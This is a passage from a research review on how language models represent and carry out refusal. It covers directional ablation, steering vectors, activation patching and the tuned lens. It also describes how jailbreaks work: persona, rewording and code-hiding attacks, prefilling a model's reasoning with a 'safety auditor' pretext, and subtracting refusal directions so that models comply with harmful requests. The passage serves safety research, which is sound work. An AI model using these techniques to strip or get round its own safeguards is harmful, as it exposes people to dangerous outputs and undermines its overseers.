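For questions about the model, the ablation mostly changed how the model declined. Phrase matching showed 65% fewer refusals, but the judging model still classed 18 of the 20 outputs as refusals or deflections, including at least 11 that phrase matching had counted as non-refusals. A separate rating of compliance, from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. A researcher who used only phrase matching would conclude that the ablation had removed 65% of these refusals, and perhaps that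 the model needs the ablated features to refuse.

The pattern was different for harmful requests. Ablation at layer 20 removed six formal refusals. One was replaced by a deflection and five by outputs that were neither formal refusals nor deflections. Such outputs are not necessarily harmful compliance. Ablation at layer 31 removed five formal refusals, three of which became deflections.

Khindkar and Povarova also changed the wording of refusals on purpose. They added a harmful-minus-normal direction while the model answered ten questions about itself. The model still mostly refused, but it used words and phrases from a list associated with harm more often, up from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. The list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals.

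### One mechanism or several

The best evidence for several mechanisms comes from the same ablations. Zeroing the features for harmful requests lowered phrase-matched refusal of those requests to 55% but left it at 100% for questions about the model. Zeroing the features for questions about the model lowered refusal of those questions to 35% but left it at 95% for harmful requests, so the two sets of features are not interchangeable.

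Khindkar and Povarova consider whether the model has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed one shared refusal process. They favour separate circuits because the two ablations have their effects at different depths, but two detectors could also work at different depths. At layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests also increased compliance on questions about the model, which could happen if the two kinds of refusal share their later steps. The experiment used at most 20 prompts of each kind, too few to determine which explanation is correct.

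Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide the best evidence for one shared process. They obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by difference in means and by two kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they traced the circuit that carried its effect from the steering layer to the output. About a tenth of the connections between the model's components were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, and circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%.

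They then steered with one vector but let its effect travel only through another vector's circuit, holding every other connection at its unsteered value. Most of the effect survived in every combination, whereas random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10% of it. This shows that the vectors' effects can travel by the same route, which similar benchmark effects alone would not show. However, all three vectors entered at the same layer, and the experiment traced steering rather than ordinary refusals, so it cannot show whether the model has separate detectors in earlier layers.

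In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has a request beyond the model's knowledge, an unsafe request, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the similarity between the directions for the two types of refusal was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. This is higher than nearly all the similarities between safety directions and the four "cannot answer" directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some of the differences in that paper may therefore come from unmatched prompts, although the models and types of refusal also differ between the two papers.

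Son and colleagues also trained classifiers on the activations. A classifier trained to tell unsafe requests from their safe versions was right 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the unsafe and safe requests, where guessing would give 50%. They propose that a shared process first determines that the model will refuse, and later layers specify the reason. The similarities and classifier results fit this account, but they are only associations.

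The success of single ablations also counts against one version of the "several mechanisms" view, in which several complete routes to refusal are active on the same request. In that case, ablating one route would leave the others to produce a refusal, as in the earlier toy model. But ablating any one of many different directions nearly eliminates refusal of short, direct requests. For those requests, the directions more likely affect successive steps of one process, or several inputs to one decision. Other kinds of refusal may still have their own detectors, and perhaps their own routes.

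The circuit swap, adapted for ablation, could test this. A researcher would train two representationally independent directions on different sets of target answers, neither generated with the original direction. They would ablate each direction at a single layer on ordinary harmful requests and trace the circuit that carries its effect. Then they would ablate the first direction but let its effect pass only through the second direction's circuit. If both directions act on one process, most of the drop in refusal should survive the swap. If they act through separate mechanisms, the second direction's circuit should preserve little more of the drop than a random circuit would. The comparison would have to exclude the last few layers, because even separate mechanisms must converge there if they produce the same words. Repeating the test with ablations at different depths would show where any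 separate routes join.

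## Whether the refusal direction represents harm or the decision to refuse

Even if many directions act on one shared process, we still need to know what that process represents. Arditi and colleagues did not settle this, because they kept only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Their directions could therefore represent either that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse it.

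### The missing half of the data

A request can be harmful or harmless, and a model can refuse it or answer it. A standard benchmark fills only two of the four combinations:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Nearly all harmful prompts | Almost empty |
| **Harmless request** | Almost empty | Nearly all harmless prompts |

Arditi and colleagues found that unmodified chat models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, and the Alpaca instructions usually used as harmless prompts rarely give a model any reason to refuse. XSTest would be a better source of harmless prompts that models refuse.

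A simple model shows how the empty cells affect a difference in means. Suppose the activation contains a vector $a$ whenever the request is harmful and a vector $b$ whenever the model is about to refuse. If the model refuses a share $p_H$ of harmful requests and $p_S$ of harmless ones, the difference in means is

$$r = a + (p_H - p_S)\,b$$

With $p_H = 0.96$ and $p_S = 0.02$, $r = a + 0.94\,b$, an almost equal mixture. Filtering the prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, makes $r$ exactly $a + b$. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only make the estimate of the mixture more precise. Ablation doesn't separate the two parts either, because removing a harm signal that later layers need could stop refusal just as well as removing the refusal signal.

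A researcher could instead compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. The harm vector cancels, leaving $b$, only if it is equally strong in both groups. But models probably answer milder requests more often. If the harm vector is only 70% as strong for the answered requests as for the refused ones, the difference is $0.3\,a + b$, which still includes part of the harm vector.

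### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, filled all four cells with plain requests, without jailbreak wording. They recorded activations in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. They chose these positions because deleting those template tokens made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms at the template tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

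At each place, they averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the rarer cases, harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused.

| Request | Closer to, at the last instruction token | Closer to, at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
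| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations at the last instruction token grouped requests by harmfulness, while those at the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues often found their directions, grouped requests by whether the model refused.

The summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives a counterargument to this reading. The grouping at the last template token could still reflect the model's judgement of harm, because the model might misjudge some requests. If it had come to treat a harmless request as harmful by that point, it would refuse the request, and the request would be grouped with the harmful ones. The model could have judged the request correctly at the last instruction token and changed its judgement over the next few tokens. Measuring distances between activations cannot rule this out.

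*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that activations did not always reflect refusal. Activations for harmless requests that the model refused overlapped with those for requests it answered. Yet ablating a difference-in-means direction from layer 11 lowered refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, as the original work would predict. A direction can therefore control refusal of harmful requests even when the activations at its layer barely distinguish other refused requests from answered ones.

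### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal benchmark would not distinguish them.

To separate them, Zhao and colleagues used what they call the reply inversion task. They described the user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally, a harmful request leads to a refusal and a harmless one to an agreeable reply. In this task, a harmful request should lead to the agreeable word and a harmless one to the negative word. A vector that changes the model's judgement of harm should therefore have a different effect from one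 that makes it sound unwilling. These were the typical results:

| Request | Unsteered answer | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The result for harmless requests shows that the harmfulness direction can change the answer, but it is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" and a vector with no effect would also have left it at "No". The harmful requests are more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If that direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

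A reader of the online summary objected that "No" answers the question, while a true refusal would decline to answer. If so, the refusal direction had not caused a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it mediates refusal. The authors replied that they had counted "No" as the refusal in this task, although elsewhere they searched for phrases such as "Sorry". They said that "refusal direction" mainly names the vector's function, and thought the vector might produce words that mean refusal rather than a decision to decline. When the reader asked what would happen without the two prescribed answers, the authors expected some outputs to decline to answer and others to resemble "No".

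This exchange weakens the case that the refusal direction represents a decision. The task gives good evidence that the direction isn't simply a harm signal. However, a vector that made negative words more likely would produce the same results. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a better test, especially if the researcher swapped their meanings halfway through. A harm signal should change the letter in whichever way the instructions require, while a signal for negative words should have little effect on it. Epifantsev and colleagues found a related result, that removing a refusal direction barely changed a model's multiple-choice answers to hazardous questions.

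The effect of the harmfulness direction also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the task on newer models and found that adding the direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama-3.1 8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which compared the direction with random vectors of the same length, the direction reversed no replies and pushed them slightly towards calling requests safe, so the causal evidence from this replication comes from Qwen.

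### Harm or harmful-sounding words

The name "harmfulness direction" needs the same scrutiny as "refusal direction". Harmful and harmless prompts differ in vocabulary, so a direction that separates them might respond to particular words. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tested this on 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which are versions saved across its training. At each checkpoint they computed directions from Alpaca prompts and several categories of harmful prompts, then measured how often a random harmful test prompt scored higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance).

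The score was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model's weights were close to random and it could not have learned what harm is. Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts. On the reworded prompts, the score fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints but was high by the end of training. The finished model therefore seems to represent something beyond vocabulary, although a high score on the original prompts alone would not have shown this.

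The rare cells in Zhao and colleagues' data partly guard against this problem. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain dangerous-sounding words, as the prompts in XSTest do. If the refused harmless requests in this data did too, a direction that responded only to vocabulary would have placed them in the harmful group at the last instruction token. They fell in the harmless group instead.

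### The interchange test on OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson instead asked which information the refusal signal depends on. The experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests to OLMo-3 7B. In an illustrative pair, one request is for help embezzling from an employer and the other is for help managing the employer's money honestly. The experiment used a form of activation patching to swap information between the model's runs on the two requests in a pair, at the template token just before the answer.

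Reblitz-Richardson first measured the effect of a full patch on two signals. One was the component along a refusal direction, and the other was the component along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements. The next step was to patch only the part of the activation that lay along $k$ directions associated with moral content, which came from comparing moral texts with neutral ones. For either signal, the share of the effect that survives is

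$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of patching only the } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of the full patch}}$$

| Moral directions patched | Share of effect on refusal signal | Share of effect on judgement signal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Random directions had almost no effect. Patching more moral directions kept increasing the effect on the judgement signal, but the effect on the refusal signal stopped growing after three. A single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, slightly more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on the broader moral content the model uses to judge right and wrong.

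The contrast with moral judgement is suggestive, but 42 pairs are too few to establish it. A direct comparison of the two signals gave a difference of 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle this. The first 23 pairs supported the conclusion. The 19 added later gave a result in the same direction, but it was inconclusive on its own.

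The claim that refusal depends on harm has a larger gap. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, the other two-thirds comes from differences between the paired requests that this direction doesn't capture. Those could be differences in harm that no single direction captures, or differences in topic or wording. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, of the moral content tested, harm accounts for most of the influence on the refusal signal.

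The experiment also measured a component of the activations rather than whether the model refused. OLMo-3 was a poor model for measuring refusals, because it refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests in a set graded by the severity of the user's intent. Its refusal signal also isn't simply related to its behaviour. On 100 other harmful requests, removing a refusal direction from the output of layer 16 raised refusals from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a refusal direction by editing the weights instead, the refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero.

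The increase may occur because many of these requests normally have a negative component along the direction, so setting it to zero moves them towards refusal. Whatever the cause, the two edits gave opposite results even though they used the same kind of direction with the same label.

### A different result for Llama

At layer 12 of Llama-3.1 8B, patching the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on the refusal signal and 79% of that on the judgement signal. Patching the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on the refusal signal. In this model, refusal seems to depend on much the same moral content as judgement does.

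The choice of layer affects how different the two models look. OLMo-3's shares for refusal and judgement were 0.24 and 0.66 at layer 16, the source of its main result, but 0.43 and 0.53 at layer 12. Reblitz-Richardson used layer 12 for the comparison because Llama's decision to refuse appears to form before layer 16, but acknowledges that other layers would also have been reasonable. Llama's share for refusal is still much larger than OLMo-3's at the same depth, so the choice of layer does not explain the whole difference.

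Ablation provides separate evidence that refusal and moral judgement overlap in Llama. After Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, the model's accuracy on 48 moral judgement questions fell from 75% to 60.4%. Removing random directions left it at 74.7% on average. Llama's refusal rate fell from 90% to 47.5%, so the model could still refuse without the direction. A researcher who measured only refusal would have missed the change in moral judgement. The same kind of edit did not reduce OLMo-3's accuracy, which went from 75% to 79%.

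The evidence from the other two models is weaker. Qwen2.5 7B gave intermediate results on only 19 pairs. For GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson has only correlations on this question. At the end of the instruction, the model's refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977, but they could hardly have differed because they came from overlapping sets of prompts, which is the original confound. A low similarity between directions from two different tokens, like the 0.1 in Llama-2, is also hard to interpret, since part of the difference could come from the tokens.

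### How jailbreaks affect the two signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals in successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, reading harm at the last instruction token and refusal after the template. Only the token position therefore distinguishes the two directions, and the names "harm" and "refusal" depend on Zhao and colleagues' earlier evidence.

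In Llama, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers. Chua and colleagues therefore compared the attacks at layer 27:

| Type of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

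The first and third rows are consistent with the model complying because the refusal signal is missing. In the second row, the model complied even though the signal was present. A high component along the refusal direction therefore cannot be the decision to refuse, at least at this layer. It might be one input to that decision, or it might reflect something else that usually accompanies refusal.

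Chua and colleagues also looked at the first 32 tokens of the replies, using new directions computed from harmful, harmless and refusing text. The harm signal returned for all three types of attack, though more weakly for requests hidden in code. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it failed to when processing the request. But the new harm direction came from comparing harmful replies with benign ones, so it may respond only to the subject or vocabulary of the text. The refusal signal also returned strongly for the first two types of attack while the model went on complying, which is another reason not to equate the signal with a decision to refuse.

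### Two routes to harmful compliance

These results suggest that a model can comply with a harmful request in two ways. Its activations may lack the signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so nothing triggers a refusal. Or the signal may be present but not lead to a refusal.

Requests hidden in code appear to take the first route, at least until the model starts to reply. Persona attacks appear to take the second, as do the plain harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues' models answered. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal. A detector they built from this signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The information was clearly present in the activations, but the detector's success doesn't show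 that the model uses it.

Rewording attacks do not fit neatly into either route. The harm signal was missing, which suggests that the model failed to recognize the harm, but the refusal signal still appeared.

After directional ablation, a model should still recognise harm if the ablated direction represents the decision to refuse, but lose that ability if the direction represents harm. OLMo-3's stable accuracy on moral questions suggests that it still recognises harm but no longer refuses, while Llama's drop in accuracy suggests that the edit affects both recognition and refusal. But judging a moral scenario is not quite the same as recognising a harmful request. A more direct test would be to ablate the direction and then ask the model whether each request could cause harm, using neutral answers.

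The two routes call for different remedies. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes failures in languages with little training data to the second route, in which the model represents the harm but doesn't act on it. If that is right, teaching a model more about harm in those languages would not address the problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that, for encoded prompts, a model that no longer represents the harm needs more or better safety data, whereas one that represents it but doesn't act on it needs a repair to the link between representation and action. Refusal rates cannot show which remedy is needed. The researchers tried to determine this from the model's activations, but withdrew the analysis because their probe was not reliable enough.

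HARC is an attempt to repair the link. Chua and colleagues fine-tune the model so that harmful requests activate both directions. With $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and $m$ for a target value, the penalty on a harmful prompt is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is zero only when both signals reach the target. A similar penalty applies to the start of the reply, to cover attacks that suppress the harm signal in the prompt. Fine-tuning reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. But the training also directly rewards the model for writing refusals to harmful requests, so the improvement does not by itself show that linking the two signals caused it.

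## The same hazardous questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form

Most experiments on refusal use open-ended questions, but many safety benchmarks are multiple-choice. Epifantsev and colleagues tested how much the format matters by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both forms.

The open-ended version omitted the four answer options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them, so "Which of the following genes" became "What genes". The system prompt also changed, from an instruction to output only the letter of the correct answer to an instruction to answer as accurately as possible.

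Phrase matching classified about 10% of Llama's open-ended responses and about 1% of Qwen's as refusals. In multiple-choice form, a response counted as a refusal if the most probable next token was anything other than A, B, C or D. This almost never happened, even for questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten open-ended runs. Llama also chose the right option about as often on those questions as on questions it never refused.

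### Reading a prediction from every layer

To see how each kind of answer forms, Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, which estimates what a model would output if it had to answer from the activations at a given layer. An older method, the logit lens, feeds those activations directly into the model's final step, which converts them to token probabilities. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable, partly because early layers can represent the same information differently from the last one. In two of the models they studied, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the last token the model had read.

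The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(A_l\,x^{(l)} + b_l\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$. The model's own final steps are $\mathrm{LN}$, which rescales the stream, and $W_U$, which gives every token a score. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers add only the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$, and train them to make $p^{(l)}$ match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, leaving the model unchanged.

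A lens could pick up information that the model never uses. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed each one from the model's activations. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct letter in the multiple-choice format and the probability of a typical first token of a refusal in the open-ended format. The refusal token was "I" for Llama, and "I" or "As" for Qwen.

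| Change in the lens's prediction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal token becomes likely (open-ended) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

When the questions were multiple-choice, the refusal token stayed near zero at every layer. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the model commits to a letter quickly, which prevents the slower build-up of a refusal.

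The rise in the correct letter's probability is good evidence about timing, because the lens has to use the activations to tell which letter is correct. The flat line for refusal is much weaker evidence. Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate lens for each format, and the multiple-choice lens was trained on runs that nearly always ended in a letter. It could match those runs by giving "I" a low probability whatever the activations contained. Applying the open-ended lens to the multiple-choice activations, or training one lens on both formats, would better test whether a refusal signal is present.

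### When ablating the refusal direction changes nothing

Epifantsev and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from a separate dataset, BeaverTails, and measured how closely Llama's activations aligned with it at layer 11. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity was about 0.11 to 0.12 without the answer options and 0.035 to 0.038 with them. The multiple-choice versions therefore scored almost as low as benign prompts, which scored about 0.03. But even the open-ended versions scored well below a reference set of harmful prompts, which scored about 0.34.

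The Qwen results point the same way but are much less clear. Qwen's similarities were close to zero in both formats, and it had refused only 67 questions.

Ablating the direction in Llama made the refusal token less likely on the open-ended questions that Llama usually refused. On the multiple-choice versions, it barely changed the probability of the correct letter. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice benchmark would see almost no effect and might conclude that the direction plays no part in how Llama responds to hazardous questions.

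That conclusion would be wrong because the benchmark contains no refusals for the ablation to remove. As with Llama-2's system prompt, reweighting by topic would not help predict the other result. A selection variable would have to indicate the format instead. The multiple-choice result is still a useful check on side effects. It suggests that the ablation left Llama's knowledge of these subjects intact, as the stable MMLU scores did in the original ablation experiments.

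### Steering vectors that worked only in multiple choice

An earlier study, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), seems to show the reverse. Arditi and colleagues (2024) describe it as having changed refusal in multiple-choice settings but not in long-form text. Rimsky, who later published as Nina Panickssery, is also an author of the 2024 paper.

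Rimsky and colleagues wrote questions with two possible answers, one that refuses and one that complies. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the refusing answer at the end and once with the other letter. Averaging the difference in activations at the letter gave a steering vector, which they added to or subtracted from every token after the prompt. These are the results for Llama-2 7B, steered at layer 13 and tested on 50 questions in each format:

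| Refusal vector | Probability of the refusing option | Refusal in open-ended answers, rated 0 to 10 by GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subtracted | 0.42 | 4.60 |
| Not used | 0.74 | 4.62 |
| Added | 0.89 | 4.62 |

These figures support Arditi and colleagues' description. The vector strongly affected which option the model chose but did not change the average open-ended rating, which could have moved substantially in either direction. Rimsky and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that vectors from multiple-choice questions generalise to open-ended text. That is a fair summary for most of the other six behaviours they tested, but not for refusal. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed the opposite mismatch. Adding the vector raised the open-ended rating from 0.58 to 1.26 but lowered the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.69 to 0.62.

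The table covers only one layer and one strength, so the refusal vector may still affect long answers at other settings. *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*, a 2023 forum post by the same first author, reports tests on this model at a range of layers and strengths. Subtracting a refusal vector made from two-choice questions led the model to give opinions on political parties and list stereotypes, both of which it normally declined to do. These are selected examples, so they show that such effects can occur but not how often.

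Later tests also gave mixed results. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tuned refusal vectors for four models on two-choice questions, then tested them on 24 open-ended prompts. On a scale from 0 to 4, subtracting the vector lowered the average refusal rating from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the rating slightly, to 2.51. Raj excluded seven comparisons for Llama 3.1 because, with the vector subtracted, the model was still writing after 4,096 tokens, a problem that would not show up in a test that scores only the answer letter.

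A single example can mislead here. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama-2 7B to be more willing to accept changes to itself, then asked it to authorise a more formal tone. The model agreed when the question came with two options but declined when it was open-ended. Yet Rimsky and colleagues print an open-ended answer in which the model agrees to the same request, and they apparently steered the same model at the same layer and strength. The broader ratings are more reliable than either example, but they are scarce. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), most evaluations of steering still use multiple-choice questions.

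The WMDP study and Rimsky and colleagues' 2023 study both used multiple choice, but with different kinds of options. In the 2023 study, one of the two options for each question was a refusal, so steering could change how often the model picked it. WMDP offers four factual answers, and the prompt forbade any other response. A benchmark can detect an effect on refusal only if it gives the model a way to refuse.

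### Does choosing a letter suppress refusal?

Epifantsev and colleagues also claim a mechanism, in which selecting an answer competes with refusal inside the model. Their clearest experiment changed the prompt one part at a time, using 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. With the options present but no instruction about how to reply, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Telling it to reply with only a letter cut the probability to about 0.05, across three wordings and in either the system prompt or the user's turn. The demand for a single letter, rather than the list of options, therefore suppresses most of the refusals.

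To test whether letter selection is the cause, the researchers identified the attention heads that contributed most to the scores of the four answer letters and removed the contributions of the top ten on multiple-choice prompts. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, while the probability of the refusal token "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads. In Qwen, removing the top heads affected the letter less, and the probability of the refusal token did not recover.

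The Llama result has a simpler explanation than competition with a refusal process. A model's token probabilities must sum to 1, so if the letters lose probability, other tokens gain it. Suppose that before the ablation the correct letter has a probability of 0.77, the other three letters 0.20 in total, "I" 0.0075 and all remaining tokens 0.0225. If the ablation divides the weight of every letter by eight and leaves the other weights unchanged, then after rescaling to a total of 1, the correct letter falls to 0.64 and "I" rises to 0.05. These values almost exactly match the experiment, and the calculation doesn't involve refusal, although I invented the figures for the other three letters and the remaining tokens.

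Removing random heads doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't lower the letters' scores. A better control would lower those scores directly at the output by the same amount as the ablation does and check whether "I" rises as much. Another would compare "I" with "The" and "To", the most common first tokens of Llama's open-ended answers that were not refusals. If those tokens gained as much as "I", the ablation would have weakened the letters without specifically promoting refusal.

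The order of the layers also weakens the claim. The ablated heads are in layers 24 to 31, well after the correct letter becomes likely at layers 15 to 18, so they probably help to write the letter more than to choose it. They also cannot explain why alignment with the refusal direction is already low at layer 11, because later layers do not affect earlier ones while the model reads the prompt. The choice of letter might begin before the lens detects it. Even so, the instruction to reply with a letter could both weaken the refusal signal and start the search for an answer, without either process suppressing the other.

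The ablation also had a much smaller effect than removing the instruction, raising the probability of "I" by about 0.04 compared with about 0.45. In Llama's ordinary open-ended responses, "I" was a good proxy for refusal, opening 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other answers. But an ablated model given four options might begin with "I" without refusing, as in "I think the answer is B".

By the standard applied to the refusal direction, the study shows that the answer format changes refusal in Llama and gives weaker evidence of the same in Qwen. Its evidence that answer selection causes the change comes from one model and one token, and Epifantsev and colleagues limit the causal claim to Llama. They did not measure the separate harmfulness direction, so they cannot rule out that the instruction stops Llama from representing the question as hazardous.

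Activation patching could help decide between these explanations. A researcher would take the component along the refusal direction from an open-ended run, insert it at layer 11 of the matching multiple-choice run, and let the model write a full answer. If the model refuses, the instruction probably works by weakening that component early in the network. If it still gives a letter, something later in the network must be overriding the refusal signal, and researchers could test whether blocking the choice of letter at layers 15 to 18 brings the refusal back.

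## Models that reason before answering: conflicting ablation results

A model asked for a single letter has almost no room to refuse, but a reasoning model has much more because it writes a chain of thought before the answer that the user sees. A model that answers directly usually commits to refusing or complying in its first few tokens. A reasoning model could commit at the end of the prompt, during any sentence of its reasoning, or at the start of the answer. It could also switch between refusing and complying, since every token it writes becomes input for the next one. An edit that suppresses refusal when the reasoning begins may therefore fail if the model later writes down a reason to refuse.

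### How the reasoning affects refusal

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports experiments on four open models. Three learned to reason by imitating larger models: Qwen3-8B and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama 8B and one on Qwen 7B. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, to reason about written safety policies.

For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers sampled five chains of thought, then five answers from each, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. The activations on the prompt's tokens are the same in every run, so any difference between the answers must come from the text sampled afterwards. Holding the chain of thought fixed lowered the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.212 to 0.108 in the Llama distillation and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS.

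Part of that drop would occur even if the reasoning made no difference. If one of a prompt's 25 answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is about 0.20 across all 25 but averages 0.08 within the five groups. Results on individual prompts are more convincing evidence that the reasoning matters. For a request about identity theft, the Llama distillation refused every time after three of its five chains of thought and complied every time after the other two.

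On prompts like this, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. When the reasoning opened with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average score was 0.98. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average was 0.00. The Qwen distillation, which had the same teacher, scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two openings. In GPT-OSS, the outcome was determined more gradually. The researchers chose these prompts because the reasoning affected the outcome, so the results do not show how often the first sentence is decisive in general.

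Reblitz-Richardson wrote part of GPT-OSS's reasoning for it (prefilling) to test whether this changed which requests it refused. When the text argued that a benign request was dangerous, the model refused 7 out of 7 requests. When the text argued that a harmful request was legitimate, for instance because the user was a safety auditor, the model complied with 6 out of 10 requests that it normally refused, and with 5 out of 10 in a repeat.

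An earlier version of the second test produced no reversals in seven attempts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, points out that this result doesn't establish that refusals are irreversible, because it is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 43%. The later prefills also lowered the component along the refusal direction, but the components along about one in five random directions changed by as much, so the reversals don't show that the refusal direction mediated the effect.

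### Steering with the reasoning held fixed

An edit to a reasoning model can change the answer directly, or change the reasoning and so change the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these two effects in the Llama distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They computed a difference in means between 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless Alpaca requests, at the last template token after the instruction. They then subtracted this direction while the model answered 100 JailbreakBench requests, all of which it normally refused. In some runs they kept the model's original reasoning, and in others they let it write new reasoning under steering. They also inserted the new reasoning into runs without steering. These are the shares of answers that a harm classifier counted as compliance:

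| Reasoning | No steering during the answer | Steering during the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| Written under steering | 48% | 94% |

Steering changes some answers even when the reasoning supports refusal, and the altered reasoning changes some answers even without steering. If combining the two changed only the answers that one of them changes alone, the combined rate could be at most 39% + 48% = 87%. The observed 94% suggests that a few answers changed only when both were applied. But the 7-point excess is small, and the classifier agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 test responses. Each steering figure is also the best result across layers, so the figures may come from different layers.

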